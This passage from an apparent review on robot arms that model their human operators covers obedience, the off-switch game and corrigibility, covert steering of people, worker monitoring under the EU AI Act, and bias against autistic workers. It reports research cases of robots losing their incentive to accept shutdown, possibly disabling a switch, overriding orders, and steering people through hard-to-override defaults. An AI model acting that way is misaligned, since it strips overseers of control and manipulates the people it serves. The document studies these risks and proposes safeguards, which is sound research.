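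Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone replanned continually and rejected positions where it estimated more than a 1% chance of collision. The study compared adjusting β with fixing it at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people went to an unlisted goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Keeping β low throughout therefore did not work as well as adjusting it.

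The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that they wouldn't. It also underestimates the collision risk along a whole path, because it uses only the riskiest moment. The delivery arm would still need its fixed stopping distance. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work, using specialised hardware for the calculations.

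### Finding out what the model lacks

A low β indicates that something is wrong with the model but not what. Recent studies try to identify the missing piece.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that infers from people's movements whether they are paying attention to the danger it poses. If they are unaware of the robot or unwilling to avoid it, the robot doesn't assume they will get out of its way. The delivery arm could use such an estimate when a worker walks down the aisle looking at a phone.

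The operator's goal may also be missing from the robot's list. *GUIDER* (2026) has no fixed list of goals. It uses the robot's camera and the movement of the arm to assign probabilities to the objects the robot could grasp, so a tape measure would become a possible goal as soon as the camera detected it. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of a robot arm, sometimes on tasks for which it had no stored skills. An earlier system, CASPER, took longer on these tasks because it kept trying to infer the goal but could not add new goals to its library. The new system could add goals, and its help improved with repetition.

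Preferences are harder to detect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the worker always stacks panels 10 centimetres from the edge but at many different angles, the distance probably matters to them. They may not care about the angle, or they may have been unable to control it with the joystick. The robot explains in words what it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. These requests recovered people's preferences better than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to correct the robot's initial estimate and to choose which options to ask people to compare. The method still needs a list of candidate features, so it can't discover a preference about anything not on it.

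### Obeying the order or the wish behind it

The worker can also correct the arm by moving, but some movements reveal too little, and an order such as "bring a bracket" is much clearer. Suppose the only sensible first step towards a bracket is to the right, while left and right are equally sensible for a tape measure because there is one at each end of the rack. If the arm initially gives the bracket a probability of 0.1, one step to the right raises it only to 0.18, even if the worker never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that such limits arise whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another.

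The order could still be a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. They prove that the second robot, if its model is correct, does at least as well on average, and does better unless the person's orders are always right. It can infer from a hundred earlier orders that today's is probably a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

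For example, suppose the assembly plan and past orders give a 95% probability that the worker needs a bracket, but the worker says "panel". If the worker names the wrong part 10% of the time, the probability that they really want a panel is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

If the worker names the wrong part 10% of the time, the arm would do better to bring a bracket. But if the error rate is only 1%, the probability that the worker wants the panel is 0.84. An arm that wrongly assumes the 10% rate would then ignore the order and usually bring the wrong part.

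Milli and colleagues find that a simpler robot avoids this problem by ignoring its initial expectations and picking the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. In the example, it would bring the panel with either error rate. They prove that assuming the wrong rationality level never changes this robot's actions if the person is noisily rational, although it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot. The simpler robot is also at least as likely as any other robot of this type to follow the first order it receives.

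A missing feature is more serious, and it affects the simpler robot too. Suppose the arm can put parts in three places on the bench. One is near and uncluttered, one is far and cluttered, and the third is halfway between them in both distance and clutter. No weighting of the two makes the middle place the single best. If the worker orders parts put there because the light is better, and the arm's model has no feature for light, the arm will never follow the order, however often the worker repeats it.

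In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still eventually did as well as possible. Leaving out a feature is therefore riskier than including an irrelevant one when the robot must decide whether to follow an order. A deployer who removes a variable to simplify the model should check whether the model can still explain all reasonable orders.

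Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers. For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With a complete set of features, the calculated action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

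Their robots can only obey or disobey, but the delivery arm can also ask, "A panel? The plan says bracket." At the 10% error rate, bringing the bracket saves about 4 seconds on average, while asking saves 15. Asking can therefore be better than obeying or overriding the order, provided the arm doesn't ask so often that the worker stops listening.

### Should the arm wait for permission?

A robot may also have to decide whether to give the operator a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice using a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

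Suppose the arm is about to carry a glass door past the worker. This is worth +2 if the worker wants it and −1 if not, and the arm considers both equally likely. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the arm waits and the worker always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 1. If the worker makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

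0.5 × (1 − p) × 2 − 0.5 × p × 1 = 1 − 1.5p

This is more than 0.5 when p is below one third. The arm should then wait because the worker's decision contains information that the arm lacks.

The result also depends on the probability q that the arm assigns to the action being good. Waiting is better than acting when p is below (1 − q) / (1 + q).

| Arm's probability that the action is good | Waiting is better if the worker errs less than |
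|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of the time |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

An arm that overestimates β when it infers the worker's goal can easily become overconfident about that goal, and it would then override a worker whose judgement is good.

Underrating the worker has a similar effect. Suppose the worker decides wrongly only 10% of the time, but the arm assumes 40%. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, the arm calculates that waiting is worth 0.4 and acting at once is worth 0.5, so it acts, even though waiting would have been worth 0.85. If the arm instead assumes 10% when the truth is 40%, it waits and loses only 0.1. An arm that never waits also never observes the decisions that would correct its estimate. The deployer should especially avoid taking p from a general skill score, because a recruit who struggles to hang glass doors may still see clearly that the arm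 is about to hit one.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally likely, much as the version of the game in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the noisily rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, the worker would stop the good action 12% of the time and allow the bad one 27% of the time, so waiting would be worth about 0.75. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, like Milli and colleagues, define β the other way round, so a high value means random behaviour.) *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot holds.

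Sometimes the robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want. It would defer more often, but it would also propose worse actions, and this loss grows with the number of actions available.

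### Why a stop button should not depend on the model

The argument for waiting requires the robot to be suitably uncertain about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms that this uncertainty is necessary under several models of imperfect human reasoning. But it is not sufficient. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error in the robot's model of the reward removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command, so it ignores the person when that model needs correcting.

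*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can also remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the arm's camera shows a clear aisle, but a tall cabinet blocks the worker's view. The worker might sensibly stop the arm because the aisle is often occupied. If the arm can predict this, it gains nothing by waiting. The arm would do better to show the worker the camera image and then wait.

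Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a further objection to their own result. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the robot's uncertainty, the person's rationality and what other information is available.

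Carey therefore recommends systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. On the cabinet line, a stop button that cuts the arm's power directly would work whatever the operator model contained. But the arm could still bypass the worker by starting to move while their back is turned. The deployer should also require the arm to signal before a risky movement and give the worker enough time to respond, and the operator model should not be able to waive either rule.

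Orders to start moving need different treatment, because obeying them can hurt somebody. If the worker tells the arm to drive down an aisle where a colleague is standing, it should refuse. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, point out that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not have to accept every refusal. The arm might have mistaken a coat on a hook for a colleague. It should say what it has detected, so that the worker can move the coat or ask a supervisor to check the sensor.

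## What does the operator risk when the robot knows more about them?

A robot that predicts its operator well seldom has to refuse an order, because it can often arrange things so that the operator never gives the order. Suppose a worker intends to use the lifting aid for heavy panels but picks up by hand any panel within reach. A robot arm that predicts this can set the panels down beside the lifting aid, which is better for the worker's back. The same ability would let the arm keep the next part within reach all day, leaving the worker no natural moment to rest.

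### Steering through the model

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, worked out how an AI could steer somebody in this way. Their "centaur" is a person and an AI who together control one thing, such as a car. At each step the AI proposes an action, and the person either lets it go ahead or overrides it, which takes some effort. In the version they tested, the person expects the AI to agree with them from the next step on, so they judge only the present proposal. They override it when

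V − Q(a) > c

Here V is what the person thinks they can achieve by choosing for themselves, Q(a) is what they think they can achieve if the AI's action a goes ahead, and c is the effort of overriding. The AI doesn't know c or how the person's judgement is biased. It gives each possibility a probability, updates these whenever the person overrides an action or lets it go ahead, and plans with a form of POMDP.

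In one example, a person asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance the person intends to drive past, but close up they take the wheel and stop, and later regret it. Çelikok and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + γt, where t is the delay and γ is the person's impatience. Say γ is 1, the doughnut is worth 6, and the vegan meal is worth 10 but comes three steps later. Six steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/7, or 0.86, and the meal for 10/10, or 1. One step before the shop, the doughnut counts for 3 and the meal for 2.

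In simulation, the AI first tried the shortest route, and the person took over. It then learned to turn off early and take a detour that avoided the shop but was two steps longer. The person didn't intervene, because saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of taking over. The detour was useful only when c was between 0.21 and 0.4. Below that range, the person overrode the AI whenever they disagreed, and above it, the AI could drive straight past the shop.

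How far an AI can steer someone therefore depends on how much effort it takes to object. If the arm always delivers to the right of the bench, the worker might lose 2 seconds each time, while stopping the arm and making it switch sides takes 3. No single delivery is worth an objection, so the worker lets them all pass and loses 80 seconds over forty deliveries. A stop button at the far end of the bench would give the arm even more freedom. The AI in this model can never forbid an option, but that protects the worker only if overriding it is easy.

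### Better according to whom?

The driver had asked for help eating healthily, which is some reason to side with their intention over their craving. In a second simulation, the person and the AI disagreed about facts. The person had to collect food and maintain a shelter on a grid. Moves went wrong 10% of the time, but the person believed that diagonal moves always went wrong. The AI worked out this mistake within about ten steps, and it did better than the person alone by making diagonal moves where the person would tolerate them.

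Çelikok and colleagues then gave the person the correct view and the AI the mistaken one. The AI came to do about as well as the person, but by learning what the person would override, not by finding the error in its own view. Its designers had attached a penalty to every override, and objecting was easy for this person (c was 0.05). Had objecting been harder, the AI might well have steered a well-informed person into worse decisions. Only the researchers knew which view was correct, and they acknowledge that in general even the AI's designer doesn't know.

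On the cabinet line, the company sets the arm's reward, so it decides what counts as better. An arm rewarded for finished cabinets could learn that the worker skips a rest whenever the next panel is already there.

No real people took part in these tests, but people can be steered. The table-carrying robot described earlier got more than half of its partners to change how they worked. Çelikok and colleagues also cite experiments by Elmalech and colleagues in which people sometimes did better with deliberately imperfect advice, because the best advice was too hard to follow.

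The arm could instead tell the worker what it knows and leave the choice to them, though this can be slow. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that looks for good rocks with a sensor the AI trusts and the person doesn't. Say the AI thinks the sensor is right 95% of the time, while the person thinks 60%. If a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, one good reading raises the AI's estimate that the rock is good to 0.95, but the person's only to 0.6. It would take six good readings in a row to raise the person's estimate above 0.9, and driving over to the rock might be quicker.

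A deployer in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer steering. To guard against this, workers should choose which of their habits the arm may work against, and the arm should display its reason for any detour ("panels by the lifting aid, as you asked"). The arm shouldn't act on any reason the company would be embarrassed to display.

### From helping to monitoring

To decide whether to hold a door, the arm needs a record of how often the worker's doors fail, and a supervisor could also use that record to rank the staff. The ranking could easily be unfair. Two workers might each hang 90% of wooden doors and 50% of glass doors correctly. If a fifth of the first worker's doors are glass, and four fifths of the second's, their overall scores are 82% and 58%, even though they are equally good with each type of door.

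Ranking workers would also spoil the data. If workers fear that every press of the stop button will count against them, they will press it less often, just as they would if it were hard to reach. The arm would then interpret the lack of a press as approval. More seriously, a worker might hesitate to press the button when the arm was about to hit something.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), each country has to set up its authority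 before enforcement can start.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the exceptions narrowly. An employer may not monitor stress in general or look for burnout. It may measure anxiety or boredom only where these pose a specific danger, such as when somebody operates a dangerous machine, and it may not reuse the data to assess performance. It must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a wristband that detects tiredness falls outside the ban. A camera used to detect frustration, as in the shared-autonomy study described earlier, would be much harder to justify on a cabinet line.

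One part of the guidelines could affect far more robots. *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering intentions, although the article doesn't mention them. The Commission also counts gait, gestures and other body movements as possible biometric data. Read literally, the guidelines might ban a robot arm that infers from a worker's movements that they want a bracket.

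The Commission probably didn't intend that. Its examples are states such as anger, sadness and boredom, and its reasons are that emotion recognition is unreliable and that employers hold power over workers. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Until the question is settled, a cautious deployer could rely more on the parts list and on a button for choosing the next part, though this would take some of the worker's time and attention.

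### Scores, records and consent

Systems that evaluate workers remain legal in the EU but will face stricter rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or to allocate tasks by individual behaviour or traits. An arm that sends glass doors to whichever worker has the best record would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether the rules cover an arm that only decides when to hold a door.

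Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system stays in that class even if the provider adds a human reviewer or splits it into several programs that together serve the same purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include predicting somebody's performance at work, which is what a capability model does.

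These duties, which include telling workers about the system beforehand and having competent people oversee it, were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moves the AI that keeps machinery safe into the rules for machines, with new requirements due by 2 August 2028. The arm's stopping system and its file on the worker may therefore come under different laws.

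The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers that file, and the 2026 amendment does not change that. The company needs a lawful reason to collect the data, must state the purpose, and may keep only what that purpose requires, for only as long as necessary. Workers can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. A company that recorded failed doors so that the arm could help would struggle to justify using those records in a disciplinary hearing.

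The US state of Illinois relies more on consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. A company must say in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. However, an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, whereas European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely. The Illinois act has no special rule on emotions. A robot arm that scanned the worker's face to detect frustration would need a release, but one that used only heart rate would probably fall outside the act.

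### A model of the typical mind

Limits on data don't help a worker whom the arm simply misreads. Many operator models assume that people show what they know or want in the usual way. Suppose workers who have noticed the arm approaching glance at it 90% of the time, while those who haven't noticed it happen to look that way 20% of the time. If the arm starts with even odds and sees no glance, it calculates the probability that the worker has noticed it as

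0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11

The arm therefore slows down and sounds a warning. But some people notice things without looking at them. If a worker glances at the arm 20% of the time whether or not they have noticed it, a missing glance is no evidence either way, and the probability that they have noticed the arm should stay at 0.5. The arm will give this worker needless warnings all day, and may record them as inattentive.

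In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) think that robotics should abandon the concept of theory of mind altogether. Much of the research behind the concept compared "normal" children with autistic children, who supposedly lacked the ability. Elmadagli and Renoux call this circular, because researchers used the ability's supposed absence in autistic children to establish that other children had it.

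They also doubt that the false-belief task measures what it is meant to measure. Many autistic people pass it, and some non-autistic people fail it. When autistic people's scores improve, their parents and teachers don't rate them as better adjusted socially. The results also depend on language. Deaf children whose deaf parents are native signers develop typically on such measures, while those in hearing families without native signers fall behind.

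Robot designers should pay most attention to what the autistic scholar Damian Milton calls the double empathy problem. Autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. Elmadagli and Renoux cite a study by Sheppard and colleagues in which non-autistic people struggled to interpret autistic people's mental states from their body language. They also cite reviews which found that human-robot interaction studies rely too heavily on Western, able-bodied and neurotypical participants. A model fitted to such participants could easily misread an autistic worker, just as a non-autistic colleague might.

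The Commission's guidelines illustrate the one-sided view. They allow emotion recognition that assists autistic employees, for instance by helping them understand their colleagues' emotions. On Milton's account, the colleagues need just as much help understanding their autistic coworkers.

Elmadagli and Renoux make a stronger case against the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind than against the concept itself. They argue that nobody can really read minds, since everyone's guesses about others are biased by their own experience. But people can infer one another's beliefs constantly and still do it badly. They also agree that robots need to take a person's perspective and handle false beliefs in order to collaborate, and would like researchers to study these skills without the label. The arm could therefore keep telling workers about the moved bin, but it would have to do so without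 the assumption that everybody glances 90% of the time. How much harm such assumptions do in practice is unknown, because the paper is a critical review and didn't test robots with autistic operators.

A better model would estimate the glance rate for each worker. The arm could start from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9. If the worker then glances at it on only 6 of 30 deliveries that they have clearly noticed, the estimate becomes Beta(15, 25), or 0.375. A missing glance now leaves a probability of 0.44 that the worker has noticed the arm, which is close to the correct 0.5. The worker could also choose a setting such as "I notice the arm without looking at it" on the first day, which is quicker than waiting for thirty deliveries and doesn't require anyone to disclose a diagnosis.

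The company would need more sensitive data to find out whether the arm serves disabled workers worse than others. The European Union's 2026 regulation allows the use of such data in exceptional cases. The check must be strictly necessary and impossible to do adequately with anonymised or synthetic data, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

### Safeguards and what they cost

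Fitting the model to one operator makes it fairer to them, but also more useful for influencing or ranking them. Several safeguards reduce this risk, but each makes the robot arm somewhat less capable or harder to run.

**Processing on the robot.** If the arm analyses video itself and then discards it, no recording of the worker needs to reach the company's servers. The largest language models run in data centres, so the arm would have to use a smaller one, which would probably need an explicit table of the worker's beliefs. The arm also can't learn common working styles from other benches unless the deployer supplies them. A supervisor could still download whatever the arm keeps, so the company also needs rules on who can access it.

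To store only what the task needs, the arm could keep a single entry, "hold glass doors: yes or no", and discard the success rates behind it. That entry is enough as long as the arm should hold doors only for workers who succeed less than 75% of the time. If a new gripper cuts the holding time from 10 seconds to 6, that threshold rises to 85%. A worker who succeeds 80% of the time should now get help, but the arm has discarded that rate and loses 2 seconds per door until it learns it again.

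A robot arm that no longer stores the reasons behind a worker's preferences should also obey or ask more readily, because a model with missing features can lead the arm to overrule good orders.

Workers can see and correct the model only if they can read its entries, which is difficult with a black-box predictor. The company could still use one to predict the next second or two of movement, and record skills and preferences in plain words. Workers will sometimes correct the model wrongly. For example, if a worker who fails half of their glass doors turns off the arm's help, each door takes 10 seconds longer on average. The arm should accept corrections to preferences as final but treat claims about skill as evidence, which later results can outweigh. The worker should be able to refuse help in either case.

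If the arm deletes its model of the worker after each shift, a supervisor can't use it to rank workers, and a veteran won't inherit the previous worker's beginner rating. But the arm has to learn about each worker again every shift. If it needs three glass doors to discover that a worker who fails half the time would benefit from help, deletion wastes 30 seconds per shift. Workers can avoid most of this delay by carrying their settings on a badge and deciding each day whether to load them. The company may still need a record of speeds, distances and stops in case of an accident. It can keep that in a separate log, without skill scores, and open it only for safety investigations.
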